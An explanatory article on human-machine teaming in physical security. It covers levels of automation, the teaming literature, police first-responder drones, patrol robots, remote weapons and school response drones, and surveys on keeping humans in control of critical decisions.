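# Human-machine teaming in security: keeping humans in control of critical decisions

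## What does human-machine teaming mean in a security control room?

Human-machine teaming means arranging work so that people and partly autonomous machines share a task and adjust to each other as they do it. The idea draws on research in aviation, undersea engineering and the military, and it now matters in the control room, where a company or public body monitors its physical security. Security operators there monitor alarms, video or robots, and they decide on the response or direct it. More and more of their equipment can do part of that job. Software can detect a human figure in video, a drone can take off towards an alarm by itself, and a gate can lock on a signal from a program. Cyber operations centres, which do similar work for computer networks, have automated in much the same way.

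Which parts of the job can a machine take over while a person keeps control of the most important decisions? Handling an ordinary alarm at night shows what the parts are.

### One alarm, step by step

Imagine a depot for electric buses at the edge of a town, empty at night except for the buses on charge. It has vibration sensors on the fence, cameras, a loudspeaker, gates that lock remotely and a drone in a box on the workshop roof. One operator, in a control room twenty kilometres away, covers this depot and several other sites. At 2.40 in the morning, a sensor on the north fence trips.

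Machines already do nearly all of the detection, since no operator can watch every camera on every site. A detector's hit rate is the share of real threats it reports, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless events it reports as threats. A fox, a gust of wind and an intruder with bolt cutters can all shake a wire fence, so a more sensitive setting tends to raise both rates. The operator still has to notice each alarm among the others and open it.

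The operator then verifies the alarm. Playing back the half-minute before it on the nearest camera, the operator sees a figure inside the fence with something long in one hand. To find out whether anyone is supposed to be there, the operator checks the work orders and calls the bus company's night contact. Software could do much of this. It could select the right camera, classify the moving shape as a person, follow it from one camera to the next, and compare the time and place with the list of expected contractors. But it could not account for someone missing from the list, such as an electrician who swapped shifts that afternoon and told only the foreman.

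Then somebody has to decide what to do. The operator can close the alarm, speak a warning over the loudspeaker, send the drone, a guard or the police, lock the gates, or cut the power to the charging yard because the figure has gone near the high-voltage equipment. A mistaken warning briefly embarrasses a harmless electrician. But locking the gates shuts a person in, telling the police that an intruder may have a weapon changes how they arrive, and cutting the power at 2.40 can leave the town without buses at six. These three are critical decisions, meaning choices that are hard to undo and can seriously harm someone, restrict their liberty or disable an essential service. Whether a decision is critical depends as much on the circumstances as on the equipment involved. Closing an alarm is routine on most nights, but if the figure has fallen from the fence and lies injured, it may be the worst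 mistake the operator could make. A machine could list the options, recommend one, or apply a fixed rule, such as locking the gates if a person is inside the fence after midnight and there is no work order.

During the response, the operator talks to the guard on the road, tells the police what the camera shows and updates them when that changes. A response system is a drone, robot or software tool that acts on a suspected threat instead of only reporting it. At the depot, such systems could fly a drone to the north fence, shine a light on the figure, play a recorded warning and lock the gates.

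After an incident, the operator records what caused the alarm and the reason for each choice, and a supervisor may review the footage. Software can assemble the timeline and clips in seconds, but the log will include the reason for a decision only if someone had one and entered it. Engineers can use the operator's finding about the cause to adjust the sensor.

### In, on and out of the loop

Human Rights Watch sorted weapons in 2012 by whether a person was in, on or out of the loop, and people now apply the same terms to almost any automated system. A human is in the loop if the machine cannot act until a person approves, as when the program displays "Lock north gate?" and waits for the operator's answer. A human is on the loop if the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as when the gate locks fifteen seconds after the alert unless the operator cancels. A human is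 out of the loop if the machine acts without anyone taking part, as when the gate locks and the operator finds out afterward, for example from the log.

These terms describe one action at a time. At the same depot, an operator can be out of the loop when a camera turns towards a noise, on the loop when the drone launches and in the loop for the gates. A buyer therefore learns very little from a vendor's promise to "keep a human in the loop" unless the vendor names the action. The promise also doesn't guarantee careful approval, because an operator who presses "yes" at every prompt without looking is still, by definition, in the loop. Meaningful human control is a stricter standard, which requires the person to have the information, time, authority and ability to change what the machine does.

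### Supervisory control and the ten levels

Engineers were working on this division of labour decades ago. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. Divers were reaching their depth limits. Many underwater jobs differed each time, which ruled out fixed automation, and fully autonomous robots did not exist. The compromise was supervisory control, in which a device with sensors, motors and a computer works by itself for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it from a distance and occasionally operates it directly or gives it new instructions.

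One supervisory system of the time, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had a remote arm that could take a nut off a bolt and drop it in a box. The operator guided the arm through the positions once and stored the commands, and from then on a single button started the whole sequence. If the force on the arm showed that the nut was still on the thread, the program turned it again. The operator could take over at any moment by pulling on the control arm, but by then the remote arm had moved and the control arm had not, so their positions no longer matched. The designers had to add a separate transition state for the takeover. Someone who takes over a drone in mid-flight faces a similar problem, except that the mismatch is between what the drone is doing and what the operator believes it is doing.

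The engineers also distinguished sharing control from trading it. A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, as when software outlines a figure on the video the operator is watching. They trade control when one hands the task over completely, as when the drone flies the route alone until the operator takes the controls.

Sheridan and Verplank's report is best known for its ten levels of automation, which rank ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. The table paraphrases the version that most later writers cite and applies each level to the depot's north gate.

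| Level | What the computer does | At the north gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator thinks of locking the gate and locks it |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen lists every available response |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists those that suit an intruder on foot |
| 4 | Suggests one option | "Lock north gate" appears, and the operator has to do it |
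| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The gate locks when the operator presses "yes" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The gate locks after fifteen seconds unless the operator cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The gate locks and a message appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The gate locks, and the operator finds out by checking its status |
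| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides | A message appears only if the program rates the event as important |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The gate locks, and the operator has no part in it |

The operator is in the loop up to level 5, on the loop at level 6 and out of the loop at level 10. At levels 7 to 9, the operator's role depends on whether they learn of the action in time to stop it, which is more likely when the system locks a gate than when it calls the police. The step from level 5 to level 6 looks small in the table but is probably the largest in practice. If the operator is busy with another site and does nothing, the gate stays open at level 5 but locks at level 6.

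### A separate level for each function

No single level of automation describes the whole depot, where the sensors run entirely by themselves but the call to the police doesn't. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split a task into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and give each its own level of automation, from low to high. To set these levels, a designer first considers how a given degree of automation would affect the person's workload, awareness of the situation and skill, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be.

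Suppose the bus company has set up its depot cautiously. Gathering information is highly automated, since the sensors and cameras run on their own. Analysis is also fairly automated. The software classifies the figure, tracks it and checks the contractor list, but the operator still looks at the picture and rings the night contact. Choosing an action has a low level of automation, around level 3 or 4 for the gates, the police and the power supply. Carrying out the action is partly automated, because the drone flies itself to the fence once the operator sends it, but a person handles the whole conversation with the police. The model covers a single pass from signal to action, so it leaves out review.

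A profile like this lets a machine do a great deal without deciding anything about the person at the fence. But the functions overlap. If the software labels the long object "weapon", that analysis does much to determine the response, because the operator who formally chooses it is relying on the machine's interpretation.

Some specialists doubt the model for a broader reason. In a reply to another human-factors researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models of this kind, built on stages of human information processing, may not describe what operators do in complex systems. The models' predictions differ from real-life observations, and Jamieson and Skraaning want research to move from artificial set-ups towards the problems of real operating environments. The same mismatch could happen at the depot, where an operator who recognises the electrician's van goes straight from picture to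 decision and skips most of the analysis. The four functions work well for mapping who does what, but are a weaker guide to how well the operator will do it.

### What "team" adds to "tool"

Levels and functions divide the work between person and machine, but they don't specify how the two coordinate as they work. Teaming covers this coordination. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a policy guide for the British and American militaries, defines it as a process with a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both sides. The operator's instructions limit what a drone does, and the drone's classification of what is below it changes the operator's next decision. At the depot, the drone's video might show the figure walking towards the charging yard. The operator then updates the police and gives the drone a new place to hover.

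Kaushal and colleagues expect human-machine teams to outperform people and machines working separately, because people are generally better at tasks that depend on context and machines at those that require volume, precision, speed or repetition. They base this on expert workshops and a reading of the literature, so it is more a reason to try teaming than proof that it works. They distinguish teaming from full autonomy, in which nobody intervenes after design and start-up, but accept that teaming can be a stepping stone towards more autonomy. Teaming may therefore not guarantee human control in the long term.

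*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) is the most influential account of what a machine would need to belong to a team, and it starts from how people work together. It sets out four basic requirements for joint work. Participants must agree to work together, be able to predict one another, be able to direct one another, and maintain common ground, meaning their shared knowledge and assumptions. The agreement, called the Basic Compact, is often tacit and needs constant renewal. It obliges each party to repair misunderstandings and to signal before dropping out. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital turns on the hazard lights to warn other drivers not to count on normal behaviour. A guard who radios "I've lost him, I'm going back to the gate" gives the same kind of warning, whereas a camera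 feed that freezes on its last image gives none and so breaks the compact.

The ten challenges turn this into requirements for a machine. It must enter a compact, model its partners' actions and intentions, behave predictably and take direction. It must make its own status and intentions obvious and interpret others' signals. It must also negotiate goals, make plans that stay open to revision, help to manage attention and limit the effort of coordinating. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues describe the aim of this line of research as machines that work "less like tools and more like teammates". Their approach, coactive design, later centred on three requirements: observability, predictability and directability.

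Observability means that the operator can tell what the machine is doing, what information it has and what it will do next. Klein and colleagues draw their warnings from aviation, where pilots of highly automated aircraft have wondered what the automation was doing and why. Automation can also compensate for ice on a wing without alerting the crew until it nears the limit of what it can correct, so the crew takes over late and unprepared. A drone that compensates for a rising wind above the depot without alerting its operator could hand back control just as late. Alarms set at a fixed threshold are the usual remedy, but they tend to go off too early, and so too often, or too late to be useful.

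Predictability means that the operator can anticipate the machine well enough to plan around it. The paper notes the irony that making a machine more adaptable can make it less predictable. Suppose the depot's software lowers the sensitivity of the north fence each time the operator dismisses an alert caused by a fox. This saves work, but after a month the operator no longer knows whether a lack of alerts from the north fence means that nothing is there or that the fence has become too insensitive to detect it.

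Directability means that the operator can adjust what the machine does as conditions and priorities change. One method is to use policies, which are rules that limit the machine's behaviour without changes to its code, such as "do not fly over the road" or "never lock a gate while the fire alarm is on". The operator should be able to change a policy during an incident and have the machine comply at once.

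Both the operator and the machine have to do all of this, and it takes effort. During an army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display, and the brigade commander phoned a staff member because nothing on the system showed whether that person had noticed it. Control-room software can make such calls unnecessary by showing who has opened an alert, but it can also add to the burden if it keeps sending prompts while the operator is on the phone with the police.

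### Teammate or tool?

Ben Shneiderman, in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from the book *Human-Centered AI*, argues that people and computers are too different for a computer to be called a teammate. He prefers "tele-bots", meaning devices under human control. Computers are never legally or morally liable or accountable, he writes, and the US Air Force began to say "remotely piloted" instead of "unmanned" aircraft to make clear that people are responsible. He adds that engineers who picture a teammate tend to copy people and neglect what computers do better. One team building a rescue robot, for example, had it describe its video to the operators in text messages, when they would have learned more, and faster, from the video itself. The label also raises expectations that the machine does not meet. Shneiderman quotes Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, who concluded that "robots fail as teammates",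 even though their research group at Stanford had shown that people respond socially to human-like computers.

Robbins, Evans and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, add a political objection. Collaboration assumes parties of similar status, capable of comparable intentions and moral responsibility. A machine may have wide freedom in how it pursues a goal, but a person always chooses the goal, and that person's interests may differ from those of whoever works beside the machine. In most workplaces the employer will own the AI "co-worker", which makes it an extension of capital rather than labour. The objection applies to control rooms too. If a security firm sets the depot's software to limit guard call-outs because they cost money, an operator who thinks of the software as a colleague with the same goals is mistaken.

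Others reply that "tool" misleads as well. Kaushal and colleagues contrast teaming with artillery, whose operator knows what the gun can do and can predict the result, and which produces no information or behaviour of its own for the operator to take into account. An alert such as "person, long object, heading for the chargers" is information of this kind, and the operator has to weigh it roughly like a report from a guard of uncertain reliability. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* (2022) gives another reason to consider the operator and software together, which is that each can act correctly and the combined result can still be wrong. The software correctly reports a long object, the operator correctly follows the rule to mention possible weapons to the police, and armed officers then confront an electrician holding a cable rod.

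Defenders of teaming do not claim that the machine is an equal either. In 2004, Klein and colleagues wrote that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the compact that people make with each other, and they compared a future machine teammate to a young child or a novice. Some of their doubts are now out of date, because software can follow spoken instructions and answer questions about what it is doing, which few machines could do then. But advances in language do not give a program anything to lose if it fails its partners.

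The two camps are closer than their vocabulary suggests. Shneiderman does not object to users calling their computers teammates, and he praises the Mars rovers for combining high automation with high human control, which a single scale from manual to automatic cannot show. In a news article carried by the NZ Herald, Robin Murphy, a robotics specialist at Texas A&M University, broadly agreed with Shneiderman's argument despite seeing some imperfections in it, and added, "I don't know anything better." The objectors are right about responsibility, and the ten challenges are consistent with their view. The requirements of a team are still the more demanding design standard, because they cover the machine's behaviour during the incident as well as the operator's power to command it.

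Klein and colleagues want machines that can negotiate goals, while Robbins and colleagues hold that goals always belong to a person. These views conflict, but a depot system can respect both up to a point. If a rule requires the gates to stay locked and an ambulance is waiting outside, the system can report the conflict and propose a solution, and the operator then decides which goal takes priority.

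## Who decides what in the drones and robots now in use?

Most drones and robots in security work today automate movement. They can take off, find their way, avoid obstacles and return to charge, while people choose what to look at, whom to speak to and whether to use force. Only the decision to launch is now shifting away from pilots. A sensor or an alert button can launch some systems before a pilot has judged the situation.

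| System | Who starts it | Who picks the route | Who directs the camera | Who decides to speak or follow | Who decides on force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US first-responder drones | Usually a pilot or call operator, sometimes a sensor or an officer's request for backup | A pilot or software, once there is an address | The pilot | The pilot, though software can keep following a person the pilot has selected | Officers on the ground (the drone is unarmed) |
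| British police trials | Police staff, with automated take-off on trial | Software | Police staff | Police staff | Officers on the ground (the drone is unarmed) |
| Commercial patrol robots | The site's owner, by setting a schedule | Software, inside a mapped area | Software flags events and a guard looks | Software plays recorded messages and a guard can talk live | Guards or police (the robot is unarmed) |
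| Docked security drones | An alarm, a schedule or a remote pilot | Software | A remote pilot or guard | A remote pilot or guard | Guards or police (the drone is unarmed) |
| Remote weapons at nuclear sites | A guard | Nobody (the weapon is fixed in place) | The guard | The guard | The guard, who aims and fires |
| School response drones | A member of staff raising an alert, or a camera that detects a weapon | A company pilot | The pilot | The pilot | The pilot |

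### From the emergency call to the landing

In a drone-as-first-responder programme, police or firefighters send a drone from a fixed station to an emergency call, usually ahead of the crew. The police in Chula Vista, a Californian city of 277,000 people, started the first one in October 2018 (King, Major and McCollum, *Drone as First Responder Programs*, 2023). CJTTEC, a centre that evaluates police technology, divides each flight into five steps in *Drone as First Responder*, its brief for American police forces.

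The first decision is triage. In Brookhaven, Georgia, a communications operator listens to the emergency call live and mentally checks whether the drone can get a view of the place, whether the call is the right type, and whether the pictures would make the officers safer and arrive in time. If these checks favour a flight, the operator asks a pilot on one of two rooftops to launch. Bad weather or restricted airspace can rule the flight out, and when several calls compete, staff may divert a drone that is already in the air.

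A pilot can then launch and fly the drone by hand, either from beside it or from a distant desk, or the drone can launch by itself when a sensor such as a gunshot detector goes off. Miami Beach's police still fly most missions by hand, because the streets are narrow and pilots work closely with officers. But they are testing a feature for officers who call for backup during a traffic stop. The officer's body camera transmits its location, and the drone takes off and flies there without a pilot touching the controls. An officer still starts that flight, whereas a gunshot detector can launch a drone without anyone requesting it.

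Once the drone is at the scene, the operator steers the camera and tells the approaching officers what it shows. In 2019 someone in Chula Vista reported a man waving a handgun outside a taco shop. The drone was overhead in under 90 seconds, and the operator watched the man light a cigarette with the "gun". The officers approached without drawing their weapons. In a similar case in Santa Monica, the first pictures seemed to show a teenager pulling out a handgun, and the operator only later noticed a gas cartridge of the kind that powers a BB gun. If the officers had been closer, they might have reached the teenager before the operator noticed the cartridge.

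The operator can also speak through a loudspeaker on some drones, or phone the caller. Some drones can follow a person or vehicle on command. The operator often decides whether anyone else needs to come. King and colleagues describe a report of a fight at a petrol station in Chula Vista where the operator saw nobody fighting, rang the shop clerk, heard that the men had left and cancelled the patrol car. Cancelling the car was probably the most consequential decision of the flight, since a mistake would have left someone without help.

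Flying home is the easiest part to automate. After the drone lands, staff check it and record the flight, and many agencies publish the flight's path and purpose.

### What the new waivers changed

American rules normally require a pilot to keep the drone in sight. The early programmes therefore needed observers to watch the sky and a second pilot on the roof. This pilot held a controller and was ready to take over if, for example, a low helicopter appeared. These rooftop crews were the most expensive part of a programme. Chula Vista spent about $400,000 a year on pilots for four launch sites.

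A waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air-safety regulator, lets an agency fly a drone beyond the pilot's line of sight. The FAA simplified its procedure in April 2025, and CJTTEC reports that most applications now take a week, where they often took months. *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* (Lipton, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reports that the FAA granted 976 waivers for drone-as-first-responder programmes from 2018 to April 2025. In the ten months after the change, more than 1,000 agencies obtained one.

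A waiver permits drone flights, but many holders have not launched any. CJTTEC estimated that several dozen programmes were active but said the exact total was unknown. New programmes are still starting. Tucson's police and fire departments recently launched theirs and expect drones to arrive in two to three minutes, according to FireRescue1's *Ariz. city launches 'Drone as First Responder' program for emergency calls* (2026).

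EFF describes the waivers as a shift from human-operated surveillance to autonomous drones. This is accurate for the flying, but a person still chooses which calls the drone responds to and operates the camera. The first people to be replaced are the rooftop observers who kept the drone from hitting anything. With less to do in flight, the operator may also take on more than one drone.

### Response times depend on when the clock starts

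Police forces often report that their drones arrive in a minute or two. Chula Vista's average was just under two minutes, and Brookhaven's was 70 seconds in a year with over 1,700 calls. These are the agencies' own figures, and not all agencies measure from the same moment. Brookhaven's time seems to be measured from launch, after the operator has listened to the call and requested a drone. Chula Vista also gives an average of 97 seconds, but only for flights on which the drone arrived before a patrol car.

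The best measurements of drone response times come from a randomised trial in Montgomery County, Maryland, run from December 2025 to April 2026 by Scott Mourtgos, a criminologist who spent twenty years as a police officer. The University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential* describes it as the world's first randomised trial of a drone first-responder programme. Across 652 deployments, drones arrived a median of 4.6 minutes after the call, against 12.3 minutes for patrols. White's *DFR in action* reports response times of under a minute for the same programme. Both figures could be correct if White's covers only the flight. The 4.6-minute figure is more relevant to callers because it includes the whole wait from the call to the drone's arrival.

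Almost half of the drones in the trial arrived before a dispatcher had sent any officer. Some of that lead comes from the pilots hearing about the emergency sooner, because they listen to calls live and do not wait for the dispatcher. Officers in patrol cars could also gain some of this lead, because the same kind of software can stream calls to them.

When both a drone and a patrol responded, the drone arrived first nearly 74 per cent of the time. Chula Vista reports the same share and Brookhaven reports 72 per cent. Skydio's *Los Angeles Police Department's DFR pilot program delivers strong results* gives 73 per cent for Los Angeles, but Skydio makes the drone. In a two-week trial in Bloomington, Minnesota, drones went to 396 calls and arrived first on only 47 per cent, according to the City of Bloomington's *Police drones offer a new view for public safety*. None of these percentages covers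 all of a city's emergencies, because agencies choose which calls get a drone and put launch sites where calls are frequent. Brookhaven's two sites cover about half the city.

The Montgomery County pilots decided that 19.5 per cent of deployments needed no officer. Agencies elsewhere report similar shares: about 25 per cent in Chula Vista, 21 per cent in Elizabeth, New Jersey, and 12 of the first 100 flights in Fort Wayne, Indiana. Correct cancellations and missed emergencies both raise this number, so it measures how many trips were saved but not how well the pilots judged. The savings seem real, because response times in Montgomery County also improved on calls that got no drone, which Mourtgos attributes to the lighter load on patrols.

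The evidence for other benefits is much thinner. In February 2026 CLJC, a criminal-justice centre at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed the city police's claims about drones. It accepted that drones arrive three to five minutes sooner, but found no evidence that they reduce crime or help to solve more of it. It rated the claims about calmer encounters as anecdotal, and the taco-shop story, though telling, is the same kind of evidence.

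### The British trials

British police are testing the same idea under the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the country's forces. The council's *Transforming Policing from Above* describes drones that deploy autonomously from rooftops, and one that took off within 90 seconds of a call. That figure measures time to take-off, so it cannot be compared with American arrival times. The council also reports nearly 54,000 drone deployments in a year and almost 1,500 high-risk missing people found, but these totals cover all police drones, most of which officers bring to the scene themselves. It gives no separate results for the first-responder trials.

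Taryn Evans, the superintendent who leads the programme, promises that the drone is "never instead of officers, but ahead of them". Yet the council lists resolving incidents remotely, to free up officers' time, as a benefit. If the British trials turn out like the American programmes, a drone will regularly replace a visit from an officer, and the pilot will decide when.

### Do easier flights mean more surveillance?

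A helicopter costs hundreds of dollars an hour in fuel alone, which gives police a reason not to fly it. A drone kept in a rooftop box removes most of that restraint. EFF objects that such drones film back gardens, roofs and windows from too far away for people to notice them. Leaked San Francisco police footage showed how a drone could watch innocent people for minutes without their knowledge. The supplier Flock Safety has also added number-plate reading to its drones, which took very little extra software.

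EFF adds that the emergencies used to justify a drone programme may make up a small part of its flights. It cites a Government Technology analysis that found Chula Vista's drones often went to low-risk calls about homeless people, mental health or loud music. San Francisco has tested drones on lower-priority calls. Under the city police's plan, registered in *Trial Phoenix* (Coles, 2026), pilots flip a coin to decide whether an eligible call gets a drone. The trial was to compare how long calls waited and how they ended, but its outcomes did not include privacy.

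Agencies reply that they fly to calls and do not patrol. Montgomery County has publicly committed to this, uses no facial recognition on its drones and records no sound. Chula Vista's police met community groups and civil-liberties organisations for a year before buying a drone. After residents complained about filming on return flights, pilots began tilting the camera upwards on the way back. Both forces publish their flights on public portals. Police Chief Magazine's *All the Buzz About Drones as First Responders* presents such portals, and a Texas law requiring public reports every two years, as ways to build trust.

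These measures make it easier to catch an unjustified flight. They do less to limit the number of justified ones, because a force that never patrols with drones can still film a neighbourhood many times a day if enough calls qualify. A flight log also leaves out what the camera recorded on the way, and Chula Vista fought a newspaper in court to keep its footage private. The commitments can also change. Beverly Hills began using its drone for patrols, with the community's approval, so that it would already be in the air when a call came.

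### Robots and drones on private sites

Commercial patrol robots work without waiting for an emergency call. The best known is the K5 from the American company Knightscope, a wheeled machine about as tall as a twelve-year-old that drives itself around car parks and shopping centres. The owner decides where and when it patrols. The robot streams video, reads number plates and alerts a guard to events such as a person being on the site after closing time. It has a speaker and a call button but no weapon or mechanical arms, so the guard handles anything physical.

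In 2019 a woman in Huntington Park, California, saw a fight break out near a park and pressed the call button on the city's K5 robot, NBC News reported. The robot played a message asking her to step out of the way and continued on its round. The button was connected to the manufacturer and not yet to the police. New York's police tried a K5 in the Times Square subway station in 2023, but they sent officers to accompany it, so it saved very little patrol time. They retired it within months.

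Docked security drones are more like the drone at the bus depot. They sit in a weatherproof box at a warehouse, port or refinery and take off on a schedule or when an alarm trips. Software flies the route while a guard on site or a pilot in the supplier's control room watches the video. The American company Asylon, for example, sells this as a service, and its staff in Pennsylvania supervise flights at customers' sites. The customer then relies on someone who may never have visited the site to judge whether a person at the fence belongs there.

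Private and police drone operations are already beginning to overlap. In Asheville, North Carolina, the company OvrWatch persuades businesses such as department stores to host police drone docks on their roofs. CJTTEC reports that the police get launch sites across the city without paying for all of them, while the businesses get better security and access to aerial data. Drones can now reach 62 per cent of calls in the downtown zone within two minutes. But the businesses also gain some influence over where police drones are based.

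### Remote weapons at nuclear sites

Some nuclear sites in the United States have remotely operated weapons, which are guns on motorised mounts with day and thermal cameras, fixed in towers or on roofs. A guard in a protected room aims the gun on a screen and fires it with a hand control. Attackers cannot drive the guard away by shooting at the gun's position, and one guard can switch between several guns to cover different sides of the site.

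This system automates almost nothing. Motors move the gun and software may help keep the camera on a moving target, but the guard identifies the person, decides whether to fire and fires the gun. Sites keep the details of their defences secret, so outsiders have little evidence of how well guards tell an attacker from a colleague through the camera. Some of these sites also have to plan for hostile drones, which leave much less time for such a judgement.

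### Drones against gunmen in schools

In Campus Guardian Angel, a service from the Texan company Mithril Defense, a pilot who may be more than 1,000 miles away decides whether to use force. The drones wait in boxes in school corridors and halls. When a staff member presses an alert button, pilots in Austin take control and search for the attacker, using the drones' cameras and detailed maps of the building. They can distract the attacker with sirens and strobe lights, spray pepper gel, or ram them at up to 60 miles per hour. Blad reports in *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (2026) that the response crew includes five former racing pilots, emergency dispatchers, and former members of police tactical units.

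The alert may come from a person or from an AI camera that detects a weapon, according to DroneXL's *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal investigation. If the camera raised a false alarm, the pilot would already be expecting a gunman when flying the drone into a corridor full of pupils.

Deltona High School in Florida, the first to install the system, has about 40 drones, and by October 2026 pilots could deploy them there, according to Roebuck's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (2026). WTXL's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* reported that two more Florida schools were completing their installations as the school year began, and the state has paid to add three more districts. Georgia's legislature funded a trial at five schools, but one declined and the other four were still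 deciding in May, The Current (2026) reported. A charter school in Colorado is paying for its own. By July 2026 the company had tested the drones only in simulations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026).

The company aims for its drones to reach an attacker within 15 seconds, and others have described this goal as something the drones can already do. The Volusia Sheriff's Office, which polices Deltona, announced that the drones can reach any point on campus in as little as 15 seconds. But a company representative told WTXL that the first installation was meant to cover a few strategic locations, not the whole school. The drones can break a window unless it has a ballistic coating, but they cannot get through the closed doors that pupils are supposed to stay behind during a lockdown.

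Critics doubt that the pilot would know where to go or whom to stop. Michael Dorn, a school-safety consultant, told Blad that several teachers often press their buttons at once, and by the time anyone works out the location, the gunman has moved. Curtis Lavarello, who leads another consultancy, worries that a pilot deciding in a split second could hit a fleeing pupil or mistake a police officer for the attacker. The company's founder, Justin Marston, answers that most of the shooting happens in the first two minutes, before the police can usually get there. A deputy stationed at Deltona expects the drones to help him find the attacker sooner, a more modest use that requires no force from the pilot.

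Florida plans to judge the trial by counting violent incidents, timing responses to threats, and asking parents, pupils and staff whether they feel safer. School shootings are so rare that the few schools in the trial may not have one while it runs. The pilots' choice of target could therefore go untested unless the state also runs realistic drills with fleeing pupils, armed officers and false alarms, and counts how often the pilots target the wrong person.

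## Why is human control preferred for drones and robots that respond?

A person still makes the decision to use force, whether the machine is a police drone, a remotely operated gun at a nuclear site or a school drone with pepper gel. Surveys mostly show that people prefer this, though less strongly than the phrase "killer robots" suggests. Machines that only watch, analyse or fly worry people much less. The largest surveys cover military weapons, and only small studies have covered drones and robots that guard a site.

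### What security staff want

The clearest figure comes from cyber defence. Cyware (2026), which sells AI tools for cyber operations centres, surveyed over 100 cybersecurity professionals at a trade conference and found that 77 per cent preferred AI tools that work under an analyst's oversight to fully independent ones. The sample was small, and "oversight" could mean a human in the loop or on the loop.

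Managers of physical security are keen on AI. Security Management's *Corporate Security Is Curious about AI, But Is It Useful Yet?* (2025) reports a survey of about 445 security professionals, mainly members and customers of the industry association ASIS International. About 57 per cent had used AI in their security work, and only 4 per cent thought it overblown. About a third of the users said it had helped automate their response to incidents. The survey had no question about who should make the decisions, so this enthusiasm is not evidence against human control.

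Security Executive Council's *Security Barometer Results*, a poll of corporate security leaders, includes some of their reasons. One respondent planned to let AI raise or lower the priority of some alarms, but not "provide final outcomes for any security task". The same person complained that colleagues worry about AI's accuracy but forget that the people who did this work before also made mistakes. Another had seen far more errors after AI replaced staff. These comments were selected, so they don't show how many managers agree.

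Only one small study asked operators about a drone that responds to intruders. Bengtson, Nielsen and Thomsen (2024) interviewed a handful of power-plant staff and drone specialists in Denmark for their master's thesis, *From Zero to Drone Hero*. The interviewees disagreed about whether the drone should ask for permission before flying to an alarm and whether it should follow an intruder, but they all wanted a person involved in some way. A notification could be enough for a routine flight, because the staff also run the plant and a request for permission at every alarm would keep interrupting that work. Bengtson and colleagues concluded that a person should take part when the drone has to depart from its normal plan.

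Operators may also want control for its own sake. Flegel, Wessel and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomy and Safety*, surveyed 155 German control-room operators from emergency services, public utilities and shipping. The operators rated whether each of eight imagined assistance systems would improve safety, whether it would preserve their autonomy and whether they would like to have it. One such system would carry out tasks it picked up from their conversations. The wish to have a system correlated more strongly with autonomy (0.40 to 0.63, where 1 is a perfect correlation) than with safety (0.23 to 0.39). None of the systems was a drone or robot, but the result suggests that operators prefer to stay in charge partly because of how they like to work, so their preference alone does not show that human control improves safety.

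### What the public wants

The broadest public survey, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), asked 9,000 people in nine countries to rate six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The least popular use in every country was a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention", but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. The ratings of the three non-lethal uses were closer together, although one of them had AI controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. People seem to object most when a machine does serious harm without human intervention.

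Their answers also depended on what they thought of AI in general. Jungherr and colleagues found that people who believed in AI's benefits tended to support the fully autonomous weapon more, while people who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions tended to oppose it more. The first link was about four times as strong as the second.

Asking people only about autonomous weapons can mislead, because someone who opposes all weapons will oppose these too. Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) made this point in a dispute on an international-relations blog. On the other side, Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) cited a 2013 survey in which most Americans, including most military personnel, opposed such weapons. It also objected to a newer experiment that asked some people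 to assume that the weapons protected American troops and worked better than the alternatives. Support was 61 per cent under these assumptions and 41 per cent when the weapons were offensive and no more effective, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies. The assumptions favour the weapons, but the gap also shows that many people's opposition depends on the weapons' purpose and effectiveness.

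A better survey question varies only who controls the weapon. In a 2015 international survey that Biały and colleagues describe, 71 per cent of respondents would rather their country went to war with remotely operated weapons than with autonomous ones. If they had to be attacked, 60 per cent would rather the weapon was remotely operated.

The evidence on security robots again comes from interviews. *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?* (Marcu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 2020 interviews with 17 people in the United States, who looked at pictures of a Knightscope K5 in places such as an airport, a playground and a residential street. One concern was that they could not tell how much the robot decided for itself. In high-risk places, they would accept some surveillance in return for less crime, but not facial recognition. They also worried about the use of such robots in marginalised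 communities, though the sample included no Black participants.

### Is acceptance growing?

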